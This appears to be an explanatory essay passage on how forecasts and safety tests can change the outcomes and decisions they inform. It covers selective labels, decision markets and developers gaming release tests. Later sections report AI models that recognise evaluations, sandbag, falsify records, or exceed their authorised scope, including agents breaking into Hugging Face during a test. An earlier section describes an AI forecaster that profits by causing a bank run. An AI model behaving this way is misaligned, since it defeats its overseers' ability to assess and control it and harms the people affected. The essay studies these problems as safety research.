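The most direct way to measure a forecast's effect is to withhold it from some people at random and compare the outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some caregivers can use the model and others can't. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weaker evidence, since other practices may change at the same time. A trial measures the total effect of giving doctors the forecast, including any effect of their ignoring or misreading it.

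Such trials can be expensive, hard to organise or unethical. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that its results may not apply to other hospitals.

Withholding some forecasts also provides outcomes the model hasn't influenced, which are useful for retraining. For cases without a trial, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This might weaken the feedback loop, but patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast may have been healthier in ways the records don't show.

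### Testing whether a forecast has an effect

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test to run before a model is even built. They assign each case a prediction of yes or no at random, then compare how often the event happens in the two groups. The random assignment is necessary because a good model's "yes" cases would differ from its "no" cases even if nobody acted on the predictions. If the event rates in the two groups differ by $d$ and have an average of $m$, the number of cases needed in each group is about

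$$N = 3.84\cdot\frac{2m(1-m)}{d^2}$$

where 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the rates are 40% and 10%, as in the earlier example, 16 cases per group are enough. If they are 12% and 10%, the test needs about 1,900 per group, and if they are 10.5% and 10%, about 28,000. Even these numbers are optimistic. At the size the formula gives, an average result is only just significant, so the test would miss the effect about half of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases.

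Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had shown recommended items in random positions on the page. They used position in place of a prediction and clicks as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the data for men (p = 0.014) but not for women (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The test therefore works on real data, but a position on a web page is not a forecast, so the result doesn't show how often forecasts change outcomes.

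The test compares only average rates. If a "yes" helps some people and harms others equally, the averages match, so a negative result can't rule out an effect. Random predictions can also be dangerous. If doctors withhold treatment from patients they expect to die, the test would deny treatment to half of the patients for no reason. Withholding forecasts at random is safer, because doctors without a forecast can still use their own judgment. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that where effects are subtle and testing is costly or unethical, deploying a model may be inappropriate unless there is another way to detect those effects.

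### Rewarding forecasters who influence outcomes

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The bank gets a better Brier score by announcing 80% instead of 70%, even though the 80% forecast is inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues study this problem partly because of proposals to make advanced AI systems safer by using them only to make forecasts. They prove that under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, whichever smooth, strictly proper rule is used.

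When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast is judged by the Brier score, the error is at most the sensitivity of the outcome to the forecast multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. A forecaster with little influence on the outcome therefore has little reason to mislead. In the bank's case, the limit is a quarter of 30 percentage points, or 7.5 points, which is exactly the gap between the 80% forecast and the 72.5% default rate.

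With more influence, a forecaster may profit from causing a disaster. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the probability of a run depends on the forecast as follows:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. Those of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second almost certainly ruins it. The system would get the best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which would make a run 94.6% likely.

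For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that achieves high accuracy this way has the same problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to the truth.

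Even if a scoring rule produced honest forecasts, a forecaster would still prefer some self-consistent forecasts to others. With two outcomes, either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast always scores best. Under the Brier score, a forecaster choosing between the forecasts of a 95% and a 50% chance of death would still pick 95%.

An alternative is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. The trainer repeatedly adjusts the forecast towards the outcomes that the previous forecast led to, rather than searching for the forecast with the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-consistent forecast without giving the forecaster an incentive to prefer one such forecast over another. The result depends on the starting forecast. In the bank-run example, repeatedly switching to the latest probability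 leads to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above it, so starting above 60% could still ruin the bank.

Other proposals change what forecasters compete for or what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. Because one can gain only at another's expense, they aren't rewarded for making an outcome easier for all of them to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention earlier work on having an AI system predict a world that it can't influence. One way to do this is to withhold some forecasts at random and score the system only on those. The system would then have no reason to manipulate events, but its forecasts would describe what happens when nobody sees them, so they wouldn't show whether acting would help.

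## When the decision determines which outcomes are observed

Even when a test does not change how systems behave, the decision that follows it determines which systems anyone sees in use. A developer can see what happened to the systems it released, but it never learns how the ones it held back would have behaved. Its records may therefore look the same whether the test was valuable or useless.

### One record, two explanations

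In the release example at a 10% prior, 2 of the 83 released systems, or 2.4%, turn out to be unsafe. The developer's records would be the same whether the test had reduced the share of unsafe systems from 10% to 2.4%, or only 2.4% had been unsafe to begin with and the test had flagged 17% of all systems at random.

| Out of 100 systems | Useful test | Useless test |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 83 | 83 |
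| Released and unsafe | 2 | 2 |
| Held back | 17 | 17 |
| Held back and unsafe (never observed) | 8 | 0.4 |
| Average payoff from following the test | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Best average payoff without the test | 0 | 4.9 |

The developer earns 4.1 per system in both cases. With the useful test, the full 4.1 is a gain, because without it the developer would have held every system. With the useless test, the developer loses 0.8 per system by following it, because releasing every system would have earned 4.9.

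The records support releasing the systems that pass, because less than 4.76% of them are unsafe. They don't show how many of the flagged systems are unsafe, so the developer can't tell from them whether holding those systems is right. The developer learns of missed dangers after release, but never finds out which of the systems it held were safe. If it changed its test only in response to visible mistakes, it would keep making the test stricter, even if it was already holding back too many safe systems.

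### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. The court finds out whether a defendant returns or commits another crime only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they chose to investigate.

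A model trained on such records estimates a different probability from the one its users need. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), users want $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of outcome $Y$ for a person with recorded features $X$, but the model estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the chance for people with those features whom a human decided to release.

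Suppose judges release half of all young defendants, choosing those with strong family support, which isn't in the records. Of those released, 10% fail to appear in court, while 50% of the others would have failed to appear if released. A model trained on the outcomes of those released will predict a 10% risk for young defendants. If the court then releases all of them, 30% will fail to appear. Checking the model against past cases wouldn't reveal the error, because the same judges chose whom to release in those cases. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

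### Judges who differ in leniency

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. Failure to appear was their main measure of "crime" because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear in court. The judges were therefore releasing many people whose risk was visible in the records. This finding relies only on the outcomes of released defendants, so it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

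The study is better known for its simulations of what would happen if the algorithm chose whom to jail. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both simulations release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved from the behavior of released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed them for good reasons missing from the records, those defendants were riskier than estimated and the true gains are smaller.

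To deal with this, the researchers used differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 similar defendants.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
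| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails 10 more | 80 | 10 |

The strict judge jails 10 more people than the lenient one and prevents 4 failures to appear. The algorithm instead picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The records show how all 10 behaved, and 8 of them failed to appear, so the algorithm prevents twice as many failures by jailing the same number of people.

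This comparison requires the two judges to see similar defendants and to be about equally good at spotting risks that the records leave out. It can show only whether the algorithm is better at choosing *additional* people to jail, since nobody knows what the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have done if released. It therefore supports the claim that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do, but it can't confirm the full 41.9%.

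Judges may also have aims other than preventing failures to appear, such as avoiding violent crime or racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. The algorithm makes the decisions in these simulations, so they don't show what judges would do with its advice.

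### Random and staged release

A developer could find out whether its test is useful by releasing a few randomly chosen flagged systems. If the test is the useful one, 47% of flagged systems are unsafe, and the chance of releasing five without a problem is 4%. If the test is the useless one, the chance is 89%. Five releases would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

But if the test is useful, each of those releases loses \$89 million on average, and the experiment loses \$444 million in total, as much as the test earns on 108 systems. If the test turned out to be useless, abandoning it would gain only \$0.8 million per system, so few developers would ever recover the cost of the experiment.

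Experiments lose much less value near the decision threshold. If a test produces an estimate of the risk instead of a pass or a flag, the developer can toss a coin to decide whether to release a system whenever the estimate is close to 4.76%, where releasing and holding are about equally good. Releasing a system with a 6% risk loses only 2.6 on average. The outcomes would show whether systems near the threshold are as risky as the test suggests, but not how dangerous the systems with the worst test results are.

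A developer can also limit the loss by releasing a flagged system to a few users first. If 1% of users bring 1% of the gains and losses, the five releases would lose \$4.4 million instead of \$444 million. This works only for harms that show up on a small scale, and only if the developer can withdraw the system before those harms spread. A harm that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in a few thousand, and an attacker might wait for the full release.

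### What the records can rule out

A developer that can't experiment can still calculate limits on a test's sensitivity and value. In the release example, anywhere from none to all of the 17 held systems might have been unsafe, so the test's sensitivity could be between 0% and 89%. Compared with the best plan without the test, the gain from following it could be between −1.7 and 4.1 per system.

That is a wide range, but the developer only needs to know whether more than 4.76% of the held systems (about 1 in 21) were unsafe, because following the test is worthwhile above that share. Examining a few held systems closely in the laboratory might be enough to find out.

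Getting a single number from the records requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bounds when the decision-maker knows things that the records omit, and exact answers under two conditions. Among cases that look the same in the records, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of either decision. A developer that holds back every flagged system violates the second condition, because it has no released flagged systems from which to estimate how the others would have performed.

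*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* uses the experts' own judgment to fill in missing outcomes. If several experts would all reject a case, the researchers assume that it would have turned out badly. This may be reasonable where experts have good evidence that the records omit. But if all the experts share a mistake, the filled-in outcomes would repeat it. Similarly, a developer that treated every flagged system as unsafe would be assuming that its test never raises false alarms. Differences between decision-makers can narrow the bounds without assuming that unanimous rejections are correct.

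### Forecasts that are conditional on a decision

A similar error can occur before anyone decides. Suppose a company audits each project and launches it only if the audit is clean, which happens half the time. Projects succeed 80% of the time after a clean audit, and the others would succeed 20% of the time if they were launched.

Suppose a company launches a project only after a clean audit, and 80% of the projects it launches succeed. A forecaster who is asked how likely a project is to succeed if the company launches it should answer 80%. But if the company takes this as a reason to launch without waiting for the audit, only 50% of its projects will succeed. If a success gains 10 and a failure loses 15, the forecast implies an average gain of 5 per launch, but the company will lose an average of 2.5.

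The forecaster correctly estimated the chance of success among projects that the company would choose to launch, but the company needed to know the chance of success if it launched any project. Statisticians write these as $P(\text{success} \mid \text{launch})$ and $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{launch}))$, where *do* means that the project is launched regardless of the audit. The two are equal if nothing that affects the decision also predicts success. The company could avoid the confusion by asking for a forecast for each audit result.

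### Decision markets and futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to get this kind of conditional forecast. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. Traders get back any money they bet on the other options. Hanson's futarchy would apply this to government, with voters choosing the goals and markets choosing the policies. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that prediction markets have a good record of accuracy and suggests that futarchy might make better decisions than voting.

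Suppose a contract pays \$1 if a project succeeds, costs $x$, and is cancelled if the company doesn't launch. A buyer's expected profit is

$$P(\text{launch})\,[\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{launch}) - x\,]$$

This is zero when $x$ equals $P(\text{success} \mid \text{launch})$. In the audit example, the contract should therefore trade at 80 cents, although only half the projects would succeed if the company launched them all. A good record of accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because 80% is accurate for the projects that the company launches.

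The blogger dynomight makes this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). Traders should bet that people with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die, even if vitamin D does nothing, because such people tend to be richer, thinner and healthier. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives a political example. Suppose that Kim Jong-un staying in power makes both Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States more likely. A market will then show a higher risk of attack under Clinton, even if electing her has no effect on that risk. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes decision markets as a form of evidential decision theory.

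Defenders reply that the problem disappears if the market price alone determines the decision. Suppose the company launches if and only if the price is above 60 cents when the market closes. If traders have seen the audit, the price will be 80 or 20 cents and the company will make the right choice. If they haven't, the price should be 50 cents and the company won't launch.

But a trader who hasn't seen the audit may suspect that others have. She can bid up to 80 cents, expecting to get her money back unless the audit was clean. If enough traders do this when nobody has seen the audit, the company will launch a project with a 50% chance of success. Defenders answer that such bids become risky as soon as a launch looks likely, so sensible traders would withdraw them. Whether the market leads to the right decision depends partly on how well traders can tell what others know.

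Prices only have to rank the options correctly, as some defenders point out, but selection can raise one price more than another and so change their order. If an alternative project always had a 60% chance of success, a price of 80 cents would wrongly make launching the original project without an audit look better.

Making some decisions at random would solve the problem, as dynomight had already suggested in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). Suppose the company tosses a coin for 1% of projects and follows the audit for the rest. If bets on every launched project count, the correct price is still 79.7 cents. The market also has to cancel all bets except those on projects the company launched because of the coin, which makes the correct price 50 cents.

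Only 1 project in 200 would meet that condition, so traders would need stakes 200 times as large to have the same incentive to do research. One suggestion is to run many markets at once, cancel all but a few at random, and let traders use the same money in all of them.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

So far, traders have had no reason to mislead the decision-maker. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how a decision market can give them one. A manager has to hire developer A or developer B and will choose whoever is more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

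Suppose the market pays \$10,000 times the reduction in the Brier score. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If the expert raises A to 70% and lowers B to 65%, the manager hires A, and the expert earns \$100 on average for improving A's forecast. Nobody finds out that the forecast for B was wrong, because B isn't hired. The expert has no preference between the developers, but the false forecast lowers the manager's chance of getting the project on time from 80% to 70%.

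Othman and Sandholm (2010) first formalised this problem. They proved that if the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can always make honest forecasting the best strategy in a decision market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds the same conflict when an AI agent's stated confidence determines whether it gets approval to act, because the agent may gain more from approval than it loses from a worse score.

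Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty in every case only if each option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. For example, a manager could hire the developer with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other developer 1% of the time. One way to reward honesty is then to divide each payment by the probability of choosing the option that was chosen.

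| Expert's forecasts | Average payment if A is hired | Average payment if B is hired | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | \$10,000 (1% chance) | 0 (99% chance) | \$100 |
| Misleading: A 70%, B 65% | \$101 (99% chance) | −\$22,500 (1% chance) | −\$125 |

Dividing by the probability cancels out the expert's influence on the decision. On average, the expert is paid as if the manager observed both developers, so the false forecast for B now lowers the expert's average pay.

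### The price of randomising

The manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. If the chance of this is 1%, it lowers the chance of finishing on time by only 0.1 percentage points. The payments are a bigger problem. If experts lower A's forecast to 0%, and the manager then hires A by chance and A finishes late, the market owes \$360,000 instead of \$3,600. If the chance of hiring A were 0.1%, it would owe \$3.6 million. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss grows without limit as this probability approaches zero. For a fixed budget, they recommend giving each option the smallest probability the budget can cover and assigning the rest to the best option. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance to move the risk of large payments to a third party.

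Insurance doesn't make the promise to randomise credible. Once the market has closed, the manager has an incentive to ignore the random draw and hire the better developer, and experts who expect this lose their incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues accept that the promise is "simply not credible". The same promise from the developer in the release example would be even harder to believe. Taking the opposite action 1% of the time would reduce its average payoff by only 0.19, from 4.1 to 3.9, but it would have to be willing to release systems with a 47% chance of being unsafe.

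Zero-sum competition between forecasters can remove the need for randomness. The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that with at least two forecasters, the decision-maker chooses the best option in any equilibrium. If one forecaster makes an option look worse than it is, a rival can correct this with an honest forecast. A rival can also gain by being more accurate when a forecaster makes the chosen option look too good. The result depends on the rivals knowing enough to correct each other.

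### Paying for a good recommendation

A decision-maker who can't commit to randomness can ask for less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020) studies a firm that asks an expert for a recommendation and always follows it. Paying the expert for an accurate forecast of the result would be a mistake, because the expert could earn more by recommending a worse option whose result is easier to predict. Suppose the best option leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, while another is certain to fail. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an expert who forecasts honestly expects a score of 0.25 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the one that is certain to fail.

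Their solution is to give the expert a share in the project. The expert then wants the project to do well and recommends the option with the highest expected payoff. The firm can also learn that expected payoff by selling shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays \$1 for every million dollars of profit, and the firm offers ten shares, priced at \$1, \$2 and so on up to \$10. An expert who expects a profit of \$6.5 million buys six, so the firm learns that the expected profit is between \$6 million and \$7 million. With several experts, the firm mustn't let them bet against the project, because they could then profit from bad advice.

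Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment scheme can do much better without weakening the incentive to recommend the best option. The firm can't strictly reward honesty about the chance of a particular outcome or about how widely the payoff might vary. It also learns nothing about the options the expert rejected. To calculate what the advice was worth, the firm would still need its own estimate of how well it would have done without the advice.

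## When the tested party responds to the test

People who want a system released can gain from a misleading test, just as experts can gain from a misleading forecast. The release test catches 80% of unsafe systems, but that figure may come from systems whose developers had no reason to prepare for the test. Once a developer needs a pass to sell its system, it may pick an easier test, repeat the test or train the system to pass it. An AI system may also detect a test and behave differently during it.

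Suppose a regulator now makes the release decision, with the same payoffs as in the release example, and the developer gains from any release, safe or not.

### How much sensitivity a test can lose

If the test catches a share $s$ of unsafe systems and still passes 90% of safe ones, releasing every system that passes is worth

$$9 \times 0.9 - 20(1-s) = 20s - 11.9$$

at a 10% prior. Each percentage point of lost sensitivity costs 0.2, and nothing is left once sensitivity falls to 59.5%.

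A regulator who knows that sensitivity has dropped to 50% will ignore the test and hold every system, for a payoff of 0. A regulator who still believes it is 80% will think that 2.4% of the systems that pass are unsafe, when the true figure is 5.8%. This regulator will release whatever passes and lose 1.9 per system on average, which is worse than having no test. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because it assumes that the decision-maker knows how to interpret the result.

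The regulator would have trouble noticing the change, since the share of systems that pass rises only from 83% to 86%.

If the prior probability that a system is unsafe is 2%, the regulator would release it without a test. The test stays useful until its sensitivity falls below 24.5%, because a flag is still good evidence of danger even when the test misses many unsafe systems. A regulator that would otherwise withhold release relies instead on passes, and the developer has a reason to produce a pass even if the system is unsafe.

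### Testing until something passes

The simplest way for a developer to get a pass is to repeat the test. Suppose the developer can run it several times, with independent errors, and the regulator releases the system after its first pass.

| Attempts allowed | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Share of releases that are unsafe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 2.4% | 4.10 |
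| 2 | 99% | 36% | 3.9% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 5.1% | −0.77 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 67.2% | 7.0% | −4.45 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89.3% | 9.0% | −8.85 |

A second attempt passes most of the safe systems that the first one flagged, but it also passes many more unsafe ones, and passing an unsafe system is 20 times as bad as flagging a safe one. The payoffs are the same if the developer runs three different tests with these error rates and publishes only a pass. Repeating the test changes nothing if a system always gets the same result, so the harm from repeating it depends on how much each result is due to chance.

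The extra attempts are harmful only because the regulator doesn't see the failures. If it saw all three results, its best rule would be to release after at least two passes, and the tests would gain 6.67 instead of losing 0.77.

Preregistration is meant to close this gap. Before testing, the developer states publicly what it will test and what result would count as a failure. Kaur recommends that AI developers register the kinds of harm, the harm rates they intend to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. Registration doesn't make the test more sensitive, and it works only if somebody checks that the developer ran no other tests.

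### Training against a known test

Developers also change a system after it fails a test, which is one of the main reasons to test it. But the changes may remove the signs of danger that the test looks for without removing the danger itself.

Out of 100 systems, the release test flags 9 safe ones and 8 unsafe ones. Suppose the developer retrains all 17 until they pass. Retraining makes a share $g$ of the 8 unsafe systems safe, and the rest learn to pass while remaining unsafe. Releasing all 100 systems is then worth $-11 + 16.8g$. Holding back the flagged systems instead is worth 4.1, so retraining is better only if it fixes at least 90% of the 8 unsafe systems.

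A second test that the developer never trained against makes retraining much less risky. The figures in the last column of the table apply if this test has the original error rates and the regulator releases a retrained system only when it passes this second test.

| Unsafe systems that retraining fixes | Payoff if all retrained systems are released | Payoff with a second, unseen test |
|---|---|---|
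| 50% | −2.60 | 3.67 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 4.65 |
| 90% | 4.12 | 5.24 |
| 100% | 5.80 | 5.63 |

Using the unseen test gives slightly worse results than skipping it if retraining always works, but much better results if retraining sometimes fails. The test is useful only once or a few times, because a developer that retrains after every failure will end up training against it too. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep such tests under controlled access.

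A recent result from OpenAI shows why it matters which tests a developer trained against. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The drop could come from a real improvement in how the model treats limits, or from training on situations like those in the test. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, but results in unfamiliar situations could be.

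### Choosing a test in order to persuade

A developer can make a test worthless to the regulator by choosing which test to run, without repeating it or hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but has to report the full result.

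With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, so she isn't being fooled. When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for her to convict. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone, so the investigation is worth nothing to her.

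By the same reasoning, a developer in the release example would choose a test that passes every safe system and as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate. Exactly 4.76% of the systems that pass would then be unsafe.

| Test | Systems released | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| Release example | 83% | 4.1 |
| Perfect | 90% | 9 |
| Developer's choice | 94.5% | 0 |

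The developer's test catches 55% of unsafe systems, never flags a safe one and is right 95.5% of the time. It would look better than the release test in most comparisons. When the prior probability that a system is unsafe is 2%, the developer would rather run no test, because the regulator would release the system anyway and a test could only prevent the release.

The regulator can do better by committing to a stricter standard in advance. If it promises to release a system only when the probability of danger is 1% or less, the developer's best response is a test that leaves passing systems with exactly a 1% probability of danger. The regulator's payoff rises from 0 to 7.2, and the developer still gets 90.9% of its systems released. But the developer might doubt the promise and bring a test that leaves passing systems with a 3% probability of danger. Releasing one would then gain 3.7 on average,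 so the regulator would have to turn down a release that looks worthwhile to keep its promise.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) reports that the outcome is the same if the sender publicly chooses what to find out, learns the result privately and then decides how much verifiable evidence to reveal. A regulator who knows that a developer ran a test can treat silence as a flag, so the developer gains nothing by hiding the result. This works only if the choice of test is public, which is another argument for registering tests. Even with registration, the developer can still choose a test like the one in the table.

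### Who pays for the research and who sets the standard

Tests cost nothing in the persuasion model, but in *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019), a company pays for research as it goes along, as in a clinical trial. The company gains from approval whether or not the product is good, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. It stops the research when the evidence is good enough for approval, or when approval looks too unlikely to justify the cost of continuing.

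Because beliefs average out to the prior, the two stopping points determine the chance of approval. If the prior probability of danger is $q$, approval comes when it falls to $a$ and the company gives up when it rises to $b$, then

$$P(\text{approval}) = \frac{b-q}{b-a}$$

The next table applies this to the release example at a 10% prior. The points at which the developer gives up are invented, but as in the model, it gives up sooner if the standard is harder to reach.

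| Regulator approves at a danger of | Developer gives up at | Chance of approval | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76% | 80% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 82% | 6.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 51% | 4.6 |

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, the company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request, so it stops its research as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to accept. This arrangement is the first row. As research costs and delay become negligible, its outcome approaches that of the persuasion model.

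In the second arrangement, the regulator can always ask for more evidence. Since it doesn't pay for the research, it asks for too much, and companies abandon products that further research might have shown to be good. In the third, the regulator commits to a standard before research begins. It chooses a lower standard than it would demand case by case, because this encourages companies to continue their research. Both sides do better than in the second arrangement. The regulator in the table would prefer to commit to 1%, even though it might be tempted to demand 0.5% once the developer had reached 1%.

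They connect these arrangements to the history of US drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to market a drug, and doctors judged it on the evidence available. After the toxic medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more. Reforms in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, let the agency set standards for each stage of testing in advance.

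The best arrangement for society depends on the cost of research. If research is free and immediate, commitment by the regulator leads to no errors, while company control leads to too many harmful approvals. Henry and Ottaviani find that company control tends to be better when research is expensive or delay is harmful enough, because companies give up on fewer good products. They count a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of benefit to patients and leave out harm to anyone else, so their conclusion would be much weaker for a product that could injure people who never chose to use it.

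### AI systems that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI system may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters for a release decision if unsafe systems behave better when they recognise a test, or deliberately perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging).

Suppose a share $r$ of unsafe systems always recognise the release test and pass it. The test's sensitivity falls to $0.8(1-r)$. At a 10% prior, its value falls to $4.1 - 16r$, which reaches zero when $r$ is about 26%. More tests of the same kind can't fully restore the lost value. Even if unlimited testing caught every other unsafe system and passed every safe one, the value could not exceed $9 - 20r$.

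Running more trials can compensate when every system recognises a few of its trials, but not when some systems recognise every trial. A system that recognised a random fifth of its trials would still fail in some of the others, so the tester would need only about 25% more.

Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked how often this happened during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of responses in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

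These percentages can't be used as $r$ because they measure what the model wrote, not how often recognition turned a failure into a pass. In many of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour stayed similarly high or rose as the model reasoned more about how it would be graded.

To test the effect of stakes more directly, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring *below* that level would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. In that version, 10.8% of the finished o3's responses involved misaligned behaviour, up from 1.7% late in the earlier stage of training.

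Later training can also make the evidence harder to interpret. On a test of whether the model would falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in that stage to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working out how to tell which happened.

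Newer measurements suggest that many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be chance. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how well the models would recognize tests unprompted, and the results don't show that models behave differently when they recognize one.

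They also found that earlier comparisons could be misleading. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and which model had written a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing the last few messages did not remove this effect. This matters for simulations such as those of Williams and colleagues, who had a new model continue real conversations, because the earlier replies may still look like another model's work.

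Testers can't assume that a model's responses will show when it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models. A simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, although it may partly have picked up differences in style. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which ones did. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and "not always verbalized".

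Researchers can better estimate the effect on behaviour by suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested and rerunning the test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. The result is ambiguous because the signal may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, in which case it would be equally active when the request is real.

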